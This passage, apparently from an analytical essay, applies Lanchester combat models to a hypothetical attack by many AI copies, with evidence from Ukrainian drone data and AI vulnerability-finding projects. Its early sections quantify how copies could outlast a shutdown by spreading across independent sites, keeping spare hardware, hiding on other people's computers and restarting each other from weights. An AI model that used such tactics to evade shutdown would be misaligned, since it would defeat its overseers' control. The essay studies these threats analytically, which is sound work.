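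$$P=e^{-hT}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{hD}{aK}\right)$$

If h is 0.02, the copies run for 50 hours on average before something stops them all. The attack in the example needs 50 hours and has a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. With 200 copies it needs 25 hours, and the chance rises to 61 percent. A 90 percent chance would require about 950 copies. Extra copies shorten the attack, which leaves fewer hours in which a shutdown can happen, but the chance of a shutdown in any given hour stays the same. If extra copies also made the attack easier to detect and raised h in proportion to their number, the chance of finishing would stay at 37 percent.

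If losses instead struck copies one at a time, and each of 100 copies separately had a 37 percent chance of lasting 50 hours, at least one would almost certainly survive. If it had the weights, it could restart the others. Karnofsky is describing common-mode failure when he remarks that people could drastically cut the copies' numbers by shutting down a few sites. In the same essay on Cold Takes, he suggests that the copies could spread across many headquarters, including other people's computers where they hide their presence.

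Dividing the copies among several sites does not always help the attacker. Disabling 50 servers takes 5,000 hours of work, summed over all copies. Suppose the attacker divides its copies equally among ten sites, each site fails independently at a rate of 0.02 per hour, and the copies at a failed site are lost. The attack succeeds if the sites supply 5,000 hours of work before all ten have failed (own derivation).

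| Copies | Chance of success, one site | Chance of success, ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 46% |
| 200 | 61% | 97% |

Each copy runs for 50 hours on average before its site fails, so 200 copies supply an expected 10,000 hours of work, twice the 5,000 they need. Spreading them across sites makes the total more predictable, which helps an attacker with more copies than the task requires. Fifty copies supply an expected 2,500 hours, so they finish only if their sites last much longer than usual. A single site is more likely to last that long than ten sites are on average.

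Spare hardware helps more than dividing the copies between sites. With two sites of 50 copies each, the chance of success is 41 percent. If each site has room for all 100 copies, so that either can take over when the other fails, the chance is 60 percent. Both figures hold only if the sites fail independently. If copies in ten data centres relied on the same stolen password, they would all lose access when the owner changed it.

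### How much coordination costs

Some copies have to plan, check results and pass on messages instead of attacking. MacKay has a simple model of this for armies. Let N units consist of P fighters and N − P support troops, and suppose a fighter's effectiveness depends on the amount of support per fighter:

$$f=f_0\left(\frac{N-P}{P}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here κ measures how much support helps. If κ is 0.5, 10 percent more support per fighter makes each fighter about 5 percent more effective. Under the square law the army's strength is fP², which is greatest when

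$$P=\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{2}\right)N$$

Three quarters of the units should fight if κ = 0.5, and half if κ = 1. The exact split isn't critical. According to MacKay, the Allies in the Ardennes campaign had about 0.8 support units per fighting unit and the Germans had 0.5. If the Allied ratio was best for their army, his formula implies that using the German ratio would have reduced their strength by about 5 percent (he gives 2 percent).

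The model applies to copies if some of them coordinate the rest. If α is the exponent on numbers, the best number of fighters out of N copies is (1 − κ/α)N, as long as κ is smaller than α (own derivation). With κ = 0.5, the best share of fighters falls from three quarters under the square law to half under the linear law. When numbers count for less, an attacker should therefore use a larger share of its copies to make the others effective.

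MacKay's model assumes that a larger army needs only proportionally more support, which is true of copies only if they are well organised. If every copy can message every other, 10,000 copies form about 50 million pairs. If one coordinator directs every ten copies, another directs every ten coordinators, and so on, a million attacking copies need 111,111 coordinators, or a tenth of the total (own derivation). But a report from the bottom must pass through six levels of coordinators to reach the top, and each coordinator may omit something important when it summarises what it receives.

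If each copy spends more time on coordination messages as the group grows, the exponent falls. Suppose each copy's effectiveness is proportional to A to the power −δ. The attacker's strength then grows as A to the power α − δ (own derivation). With δ = 0.5, the square law's exponent drops to 1.5 and the linear law's to 0.5. Nobody has measured δ for a large group of attacking copies, but experiments with small groups suggest that it depends heavily on the task.

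The broadest of these experiments is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. Each team had the same total compute as the single agent, so each agent in a larger team had less. The experiment therefore tests how best to divide a fixed amount of compute.

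On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. One agent could read company filings while another read news reports, and the coordinator combined what they found. On planning tasks in the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a group of agents that didn't communicate. Across all the tasks and teams, the average effect of using more agents was close to zero.

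Communication used up much of the budget. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, while the teams with both a coordinator and direct messages between agents took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the average number of turns for n agents:

$$\text{turns}=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, about 22 times as many as for one. The curve is a poor guide to an attack by thousands of copies, because the largest teams tested had nine agents and the averages hide big differences between types of team. Three agents that worked separately took 11 turns, compared with 26 for three that debated. In the experiment, adding agents also meant giving each one less time to think, but an attacker can avoid this by acquiring more hardware.

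Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams, with 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Token use per agent fell up to about eight agents and then rose, while total use rose throughout. They take this as a sign that coordination starts to outweigh the benefits of parallel work at about eight agents. The evidence is weak because this part of the study didn't measure the software's quality, and an agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do.

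Agents may also fail to help each other even when they would lose nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents cut efficiency per agent from 95 to 30 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and from 45 to 18 percent for its o3 model. The extra agents still usually raised total output for the competent models.

These experiments don't set an upper limit on the size of a useful group, because their teams are tiny compared with the 10,000 agents that OpenAI says it used on one mathematical problem in September 2026, and most of the models are a year or more old. Their more lasting lesson is that the benefit depends on whether the work divides into separate parts. An attacker with many separate targets can avoid most of the coordination overhead by running small teams that don't communicate with each other. To gain the square law's advantage, it needs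 wider coordination, because the copies must track which targets are already down and move together to the next.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Two soldiers with the same training still see and judge things differently. Two copies of one model have identical weights, so if one misunderstands a problem, the other probably will too. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. When N answers are averaged, or put to a vote, they carry about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

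$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes. For example, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on an AI mathematics competition, calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

The correlation can be much higher for copies of the same model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and collected 2.5 million answers. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. It would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent if the errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high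 or too low. Letting the copies debate removed 93 percent of their disagreement but hardly any of the error they shared.

These models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and rough estimates may be a hard case. But *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar result when models rated the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, with no clear link to model size.

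These effective numbers shouldn't replace A in Lanchester's equations, because they apply when copies answer the same question and someone combines the answers, not when each copy attacks a different server. Copies that attack different servers share the risk that their method doesn't work at all.

In the earlier example, 100 copies with an effectiveness of 0.01 took 50 hours to disable 50 servers. Suppose instead that a copy's method has an even chance of working, with an effectiveness of 0.02 if it works and zero if it doesn't. The average is still 0.01. If each copy's method works or fails independently, about 50 copies will be useful and the attack will still take about 50 hours. If all the copies use the same method, the attack has an even chance of finishing in 25 hours or never succeeding (own derivation). Doubling the number of copies would then cut the 25 hours to 12.5 but leave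 the chance of success at one half.

Shared errors also keep luck important in large battles. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, gives the variance of the average action of N agents whose individual variance is σ²:

$$\text{Var}=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 10,000 agents varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones. Kearney and Martin's result that chance matters less in larger battles therefore wouldn't hold for copies that all succeed or fail together.

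### Do different models help?

An attacker might reduce shared errors by giving its copies different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that assigning a different strategy to each attempt didn't work in the mathematics competition. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had more success on seven sets of questions in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. With identical agents, results stopped improving at around four. When agents voted, 8 with different roles matched 16 identical ones, as did 4 drawn from three different models. With both changes, 2 agents were enough.

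That result probably overstates what diversity can do. The baseline is an average over three models tested separately, so a mixture may do better partly because it includes the strongest of them. All three were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a stricter comparison, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that no mixture beat the best single model.

Models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on screening job applicants. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guesses. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even if different companies made them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges,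 Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes when they judged how sentences relate. At the correlation he measured, adding more models of the same kind could never raise the number of independent votes above about 2.6.

A vote doesn't show what the best copy in a group can do, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84 percent of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. An attacker needs only one right answer if it can check whether an attempt worked, for instance by seeing whether a password opens an account. Mixing models should therefore help more with such tasks than with decisions the whole group has to get right together.

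## Do numbers decide when copies control drones and missiles?

The number of machines matters a great deal in drone and missile attacks, but a bigger attack doesn't always get more of them through. Of all the ways AI copies could fight, steering drones is the closest to Lanchester's battles, because the defender can shoot the drones down. The A in his equations is then the number of drones or the number the copies can steer, whichever is smaller. If each copy steers one drone, a million copies with 5,000 drones count as 5,000 attackers.

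### Factories limit the number of fighting copies

Erik Davis reports that Ukraine can afford to build four million drones a year. By the earlier estimate, the chips of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could run at least 7 million agents. If Ukraine launched a year's worth of drones at once, with one agent steering each, at least 3 million agents would be left without a drone.

Long-range drones are far scarcer. Russia could build about 11,000 in August 2026, including decoys, according to a Ukrainian intelligence estimate cited by Welsch (2026) in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. A shortage of jet engines slowed production, and Russia had to import expensive ones from China.

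Factory output also seems to determine how many drones Russia launches. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, found that launches levelled off from autumn 2025. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) describes supply lines and production schedules as the driving force behind Russian strategy.

Drones also need people to load, repair and recover them. Davis argues that using more drones currently takes more people. An AI system would need human helpers or robots for this work.

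Shooting down a drone doesn't harm a copy that steers it from a data centre. The copy can immediately take over another drone if the attacker has one. The attacker therefore loses machines, and restarting copies quickly doesn't replace those machines. Copies without a drone can still look for targets or design better weapons, but they don't add to A.

### Hughes's salvo equations

Missiles arrive in volleys, or salvos. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed a separate model for them by extending J. V. Chase's early work. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) gives an early account of the model, and the standard version is in Hughes (1995), *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*.

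Suppose each of A attackers launches v missiles that will hit unless something stops them. Each of D defenders can stop z missiles, and w hits put a defender out of action. One volley then destroys this many defenders:

$$\text{defenders lost}=\frac{vA-zD}{w}$$

The result can't be less than zero or more than D. If 10 attackers fire 3 missiles each and 6 defenders stop 4 each, the defenders stop 24 of the 30 missiles and 6 get through. Each defender takes 2 hits to destroy, so the volley destroys 3 defenders. With 20 attackers, 36 of the 60 missiles get through, three times the number needed to destroy all 6 defenders.

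In this example, eight attackers do no damage, because the defenders stop all 24 of their missiles. Twelve attackers, a force 50% larger, destroy every defender, so increasing the force from 12 to 20 adds nothing. Under the square law, by contrast, even a small force does some damage and every extra unit adds to it.

When only the attackers fire, the number they need is proportional to the number of defenders, as in the linear law. It takes 12 attackers to destroy 6 defenders and 24 to destroy 12. When both sides fire at once, numbers can matter even more than under the square law. Suppose 15 ships meet 10 identical ones, each able to fire 3 missiles, stop 2 and survive 1 hit but not 2. The larger fleet fires 45 missiles and 25 get through, enough to sink all 10 enemy ships. It also stops all 30 missiles fired at it, so it loses no ships, whereas under the square law it would have lost about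 four.

Hughes compares fleets by dividing the fraction of one side lost by the fraction of the other, which he calls the fractional exchange ratio. For identical ships firing one volley each, it is

$$\frac{\text{fraction of }D\text{ lost}}{\text{fraction of }A\text{ lost}}=\frac{A\,(vA-zD)}{D\,(vD-zA)}$$

as long as some missiles get through on both sides and neither side is wiped out. If nobody can intercept anything, z is 0 and the ratio becomes A²/D², as in the square law. With interception, the advantage of the larger side grows. For 12 ships against 10, the ratio is 1.44 without interception and 3.2 if each ship can stop 2 missiles.

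These results assume that both sides are ready and fire at the same time. If the attackers surprise the six defenders in the first example, and each defender stops only one missile, destroying them all takes six attackers instead of twelve. Davis draws on Hughes to argue that a weaker, dispersed force can destroy a stronger fleet if it fires its volley first.

The result also depends on timing. If the twelve attackers' 36 missiles arrive in three groups of 12 and the defenders can reload between groups, none get through. If the defenders have only 24 interceptors in total, the first two groups use them up and the third destroys all six defenders. An attacker with enough missiles can therefore send them slowly and still beat a defender who can't reload.

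### Drone raids on Ukraine

The air war over Ukraine provides far more data than any exercise. People plan the raids, so the data can show what more drones and missiles achieve but not what more AI copies would.

Russia launched 13,300 long-range drones in 2024 and more than four times as many in 2025. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the share Ukraine intercepted fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent in October. The salvo equations predict such a fall when an attack outgrows the defence.

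The trend then reversed. The table uses the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monthly monitor of the air war, including its reports on October and December 2025 and February and May 2026. The monitor relies on daily reports from the Ukrainian Air Force, which has reason to present its results favourably.

| Month | Long-range drones launched | Intercepted | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 5,300 | 80% | 1,077 |
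| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 987 |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 87% | 658 |
| March 2026 | About 6,460 | 90% | 671 |
| May 2026 | About 7,500 | 91.5% | 634 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 571 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | About 640 |

Russia launched about 40 percent more drones in May than in October, but about 40 percent fewer got through. Ukraine stopped roughly 4,200 drones in October. If it had stopped only that many in May, about 3,300 would have got through instead of 634. This comparison is rough because a month of raids isn't a single volley. Fewer drones got through despite the extra launches because Ukraine was also expanding its defences.

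Larger raids didn't overwhelm the defence either. On 24 March 2026 Russia launched nearly 1,000 drones, and Ukraine stopped 94.6 percent of all aerial targets, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted over 90% of drones in March*. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, reports interception rates of 93 to 96 percent in three of the largest raids of June and July, compared with an average of 90.1 percent for all of June.

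The largest raids mostly targeted Kyiv, while smaller ones were spread over many regions, so the lower share of drones getting through in large raids may reflect where Ukraine keeps its best defences. It doesn't show that extra drones make a raid easier to stop. If 5 percent of 1,000 drones get through, that is 50 drones, compared with 20 if 10 percent of 200 get through. The figures suggest that each drone has some chance of getting through even in a small raid, and that this chance doesn't jump once a raid passes a certain size. If so, doubling the number of drones would roughly double the number that get through. There may still be a sharp threshold at individual sites, but national totals would hide it.

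Decoys, which add targets without adding warheads, made up about 40 percent of the drones launched in October 2025 and about a third in April 2026. In the earlier example, suppose the 10 attackers add 30 decoys to their 30 missiles, and the defenders can't tell them apart. On average, half of the 24 interceptions hit decoys, so 18 missiles get through instead of 6, and all 6 defenders are lost. An attacker can therefore use decoys to make up for a shortage of missiles. A high interception rate also means less if many of the intercepted drones were harmless.

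### Faster drones and more missiles

In July 2026 Russia launched 15 percent fewer drones than in June but did much more damage. It fired 253 cruise missiles, up from 82, and 123 ballistic missiles, up from 94. Welsch estimates that the weight of explosives that got past the defences more than doubled, to about 87,000 kg. Drones caused only 28 percent of the destruction. If missiles caused the rest, each missile launched did about 33 times as much damage as each drone launched.

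Better drones also got through more often. Russia's newer jet-powered models include the Geran-4, which is about three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2. In October 2026 Ukraine shot down 89 percent of the conventional attack drones but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). A jet-powered drone was therefore about three times as likely to get through. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives figures of 91 percent and 77.4 percent for the last full week of November, although the 91 percent includes decoys.

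Ukraine's stock of interceptors seems to have mattered more than the size of each volley of ballistic missiles. Ukraine stopped 44 percent of the ballistic missiles in the raid of 15 June, 17 percent on 2 July and none on 6 July. In the same raids, it stopped at least 93 percent of the drones and 95 percent of the cruise missiles. Welsch blames a shortage of interceptors that can hit ballistic missiles. This resembles the case in which the defenders can't reload. However, cheap drones use up expensive interceptors only if the defender has nothing cheaper to fire at them.

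### Quantity against quality

Davis makes the economic case for large numbers. An army can buy more than 130 first-person-view drones, small aircraft that an operator steers by video, for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. If only one in ten succeeds, that is still 13 hits. In the Red Sea, the US Navy has used interceptors that cost more than $15 million each, while he puts the price of the drones used by Yemen's Houthi forces at $2,000 to $20,000.

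RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the square law to make a similar argument. It suggests that AI could let one side field the larger air force at a lower total cost. Aircraft without pilots don't need life support or crew training, and an air force can store them for years. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the study's example, in which 950 cheap drones fight 300 aircraft that are each nine times as effective. Under the square law, the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, against 9 × 300², or 810,000, for the other side, so the drones win with about 304 left.

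The factor of nine is the study's estimate of the German Me 262 jet's advantage over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. The study suggests that no side is likely to have a much larger advantage over an equally advanced enemy, so three times the numbers should always be enough.

But the 950 drones win only if the exponent α is above about 1.9. Under the linear law, they are all destroyed and about 194 of the better aircraft survive. This seriously weakens the case for quantity, because Horwood, MacKay and Price found that the square law doesn't hold in the records of several air campaigns. The case is stronger if the drones are cheaper. The study estimates that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. At that price ratio, an equal budget buys 4.7 drones for each better aircraft, and the drones win if α is above about 1.4.

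Published simulations of large swarms don't settle the question. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates 50 attackers against a protected target and varies the number of defenders from 1 to 70 to find the smallest number that reduces the chance of losing the target to almost zero. That number depends on the simulation's attrition model, so it can't serve as a general ratio. Real swarms, in which the drones coordinate with each other, are not yet a mature technology, according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Most of the drones over Ukraine are better described as a crowd than as a swarm.

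### Jamming, distance and weather

A large number of drones can also fail together, which is called a common-mode failure. Jamming blocks the radio signals that a drone uses to navigate or receive instructions. If a thousand drones depend on the same signal, one jammer in the right place can disable all those within range, and adding another thousand that use the same signal doesn't help.

Davis doesn't expect jamming to solve the problem for defenders. Both sides in Ukraine often adapt to each other's methods within 12 weeks, and some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable that a jammer can't affect. A jammer also gives off a signal that reveals its position.

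A drone that carried its own AI copy wouldn't need a link, but it would be hard to power. Davis estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip and a spare battery would add about 1.5 kg, but the drone could power the chip for only about 10 seconds. Most drones therefore leave heavy computing to a ground station and use small onboard programs for simpler tasks. The Geran-4, for example, can keep tracking its target after losing contact with its operator. An attacker could use large AI models to plan the raid and leave the final approach to small onboard programs, in which case the number of copies would matter even less.

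Distance reduces the number of reusable drones that can fight at one time. If a drone can fly for ten hours and the target is four hours away, it can spend only two hours there before it has to return. Keeping 100 drones over the target requires 500 in the air, plus those being refuelled or repaired. CSBA's *No Dominant Strategy* studies this problem for uncrewed combat aircraft near Taiwan, where how far away the bases are affects how many flights each aircraft can make. One-way drones don't have to return, but their range still limits which targets they can reach.

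Bad weather and deception make targets harder to find. Davis doubts that any number of sensors will make the battlefield fully transparent. He also points out that few drones could lift a 155 mm artillery shell, so an attacker may need fewer, larger weapons to destroy a heavily protected target.

Surprise can help more than numbers. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked four airfields in Russia with 117 small drones that it had smuggled in by truck. Welsch reports a Ukrainian claim that they hit around 40 strategic bombers. Russia launched more than 117 drones at Ukraine on an average day in June 2026. The smuggled drones started close to their targets, so they avoided most of the defences that long-range drones must cross.

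### How well the square law fits

Drones meet some of the square law's assumptions better than soldiers do. An operator can pick out an individual target and often see on video whether an earlier drone has destroyed it. Drones also don't panic or run away, so an attack can continue until the last one is lost. Copies that share what they see could redirect their drones faster than human operators could, as long as their communications work.

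Other assumptions of the square law also fail. A one-way drone is lost when it attacks, even if the enemy never fires at it, so the attacker's losses don't depend only on the number of defenders. Factories replace losses on both sides, while the square law assumes no reinforcements. Many drones also aren't aimed at the defenders. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates an attacking swarm that heads for a valuable target and steers around the drones guarding it. Russian drones that hit power stations leave Ukraine's air defences intact for the next raid, so an early success doesn't reduce the attacker's later losses as it would in Lanchester's equations.

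Numbers can decide the outcome if the attacker goes after the defences first. Welsch attributes the success of Ukraine's strikes inside Russia to longer range, better weapons and continuous attacks on Russian air defences, which open gaps for later drones. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, including 1,441 in one night. We can't tell from this claim how much the gaps help without a count of the drones that got through.

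Davis treats all drones as salvo weapons, which seems right for large raids. But Ukraine reported neutralising more than 43,000 short-range drones at the front in October 2026, according to UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026). That is about 1,400 a day, which looks more like steady fire than a series of volleys.

Both sides also use drones to stop other drones, sometimes by ramming them. An interceptor that rams its target destroys at most one drone and is lost itself, so this kind of fight follows the linear law. If 1,000 attack drones meet 900 interceptors and every interceptor hits, 100 attack drones get through, compared with about 436 under the square law.

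## What happens when the defender runs copies too?

If the attacker and the defender both run AI copies, doubling the copies on both sides can change who wins, even though the force ratio stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growth on both sides often helps the attacker while both are small and the defender once both are large, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. One of their main examples is finding software flaws, which AI copies can now do well. But in 2026 defenders' copies found flaws much faster than people could fix them, so more copies alone may not protect the defender.

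### Why a fixed ratio can mislead

A contest success function is a formula that gives the attacker's expected success, S, for any pair of investments, A by the attacker and D by the defender:

$$E[S]=F(A,D)$$

S can be the number of soldiers who break through or the area they capture. A and D can be soldiers, money or hours of work.

The three-to-one rule assumes only the ratio A/D matters. If 3,000 attackers are just enough to beat 1,000 defenders, then 6,000 are just enough to beat 2,000. Lanchester's laws have the same property, since doubling both armies doesn't change which side wins. But suppose the defender is building a wall along a border. Half a wall is almost useless because the attacker can walk round it. A complete wall is therefore worth far more than twice as much, and doubling both sides' budgets would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done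 better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was one reason its Maginot Line fortifications didn't cover the Belgian border.

### Points on a front

Their invasion model divides a front into N points, each with room for at most M soldiers from each side. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. The attackers fill as many points as they can. To break through at a point, they need more than B times as many soldiers as the defenders have there, and they lose B soldiers for every defender. If A_i attackers go to point i, the number who break through is

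$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\!\left(0,\;A_i-B\min\!\left(M,\frac{D}{N}\right)\right)$$

The table uses a break-through ratio B of 3, to match the three-to-one rule, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe's charts use 2. The table is calculated for ten points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 700 |
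| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 800 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 0 |

The overall ratio is one to one in every row. When both armies are small, the defenders are spread thinly along the front, so the attackers can reach ten to one at a single point. As the armies grow, the attackers run out of room to concentrate. With 334 defenders at each point, an attacking army of any size fails to break through, because a three-to-one advantage would take 1,002 soldiers at a point that has room for only 1,000.

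That last result depends heavily on the assumption that each point is attacked only once. The first 1,000 attackers would kill 333 of the 334 defenders, so a second wave would get through easily. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that further rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but say they haven't explored this in depth. Whether they do matters a lot for an attacker that can restart its copies and send them again.

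Their example is the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land, which forced the defenders to spread out. The Allies then concentrated on five beaches, where crowding was already a problem. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have held every plausible landing site more easily, while with much smaller armies the Allies might have landed too few men to achieve anything inland.

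### Undiscovered software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Garfinkel and Dafoe suppose that a system has a fixed number of flaws, V, and that both sides search for them at random. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker finds min(V, A) flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction (V − min(V, D))/V of them, so the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

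$$E[S]=\min(V,A)\times\frac{V-\min(V,D)}{V}$$

With ten flaws in all, the results are:

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When both sides search a little, they usually find different flaws, so the attacker keeps nearly everything it finds, but the defender has already found most of those flaws if both search a lot. The force ratio needed for one zero-day falls from 1.1 at the lowest effort in the table to 0.4 at an effort of 5, then rises again.

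The attacker's expected number of zero-days starts to fall once each side has found half the flaws, but a large system becomes safe only much later. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99 percent of them, the attacker still expects about ten zero-days. Finding the last flaws is also harder than the formula implies, because copies that search at random keep finding flaws they already know. If each unit of effort turns up one random flaw, old or new, an effort of 10 on both sides leaves the attacker with about 2.3 zero-days out of ten flaws instead of none, and an effort of 30 leaves about 0.4 (own derivation). The number of zero-days still rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe say it should with diminishing returns, but the defender needs far more copies to benefit from the fall.

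### Missiles and swarms

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- **Local defence superiority.** A defender who fully covers a point can stop any attack there.
- **Defensive saturation.** With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker can get well ahead at one point or more.
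- **Aggregative success.** The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any of them.

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. In a model they take from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, the defender divides D interceptors evenly among A missiles. Each interceptor stops its missile with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the target with probability Q:

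$$E[S]=Q\,A\,(1-P)^{D/A}$$

Suppose each interceptor has a 0.5 chance (P) of stopping a missile, a missile that gets through has a 0.8 chance (Q) of hitting, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Ten missiles then score 2 hits on average and a hundred score 20, so the attacker gains when both sides grow in proportion. The defender could reverse this only with a solid wall of interceptors, and interceptors packed that densely would get in each other's way.

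Defensive drones might come closer to forming a wall, because they can hover in place, coordinate their movements and fight several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that large swarms on both sides would eventually favour the defender.

### New flaws and slow patches

Both of the main models leave out time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the number of flaws is finite "for any fixed system", but developers keep changing their software and adding new flaws. Users also stay exposed until they install a patch, even if the defender has known about the flaw for months.

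Flaws often take a long time to fix. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) reports one study in which serious flaws took an average of 55 days to fix, and another in which half the flaws in third-party components were still open after 358 days. Even a finished fix may not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers made in a project's main code but never carried over to a released version.

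A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters (own derivation). Suppose u new flaws appear each week, each side takes 1/s weeks on average to find any given flaw, and the defender needs another L weeks to get a patch installed. Over the long run, the number of flaws that the attacker knows and can still use is

$$u\left(L+\frac{e^{-sL}}{2s}\right)$$

The table assumes ten new flaws a week.

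| Average time for each side to find a flaw | Usable flaws, instant patches | Usable flaws, patches after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 250 | 293 |
| 10 weeks | 50 | 102 |
| 1 week | 5 | 80 |

Faster searching on both sides helps the defender in both columns. But with an eight-week delay, the number of usable flaws can't fall below uL, or 80, however many copies the defender runs. To get below that, developers have to patch faster or write fewer flaws. AI could make it harder to write fewer flaws. In a footnote, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* warns that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand, so that flaws multiply faster than tools can find them.

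### What defenders' copies have found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has had the most encouraging results. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws in one version of Firefox. Two versions later, it fixed 271 more, found by an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. But the increase from 22 to 271 doesn't show this. A series of equally thorough searches that each found fewer flaws would be evidence that Mozilla was running out of them.

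Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a wider effort, in which about 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview on their own software. In about a month they found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found about 23,000 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91 percent were real and that 62 percent were high or critical.

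Fixes came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source developers, who had fixed 97, according to dashboard figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic noted that many reports were recent and that it might have missed some fixes, but also that some developers had asked it to slow down. Almost five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which about 2,500 had reached developers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard reported 421, which is still less than 2 percent of the findings.

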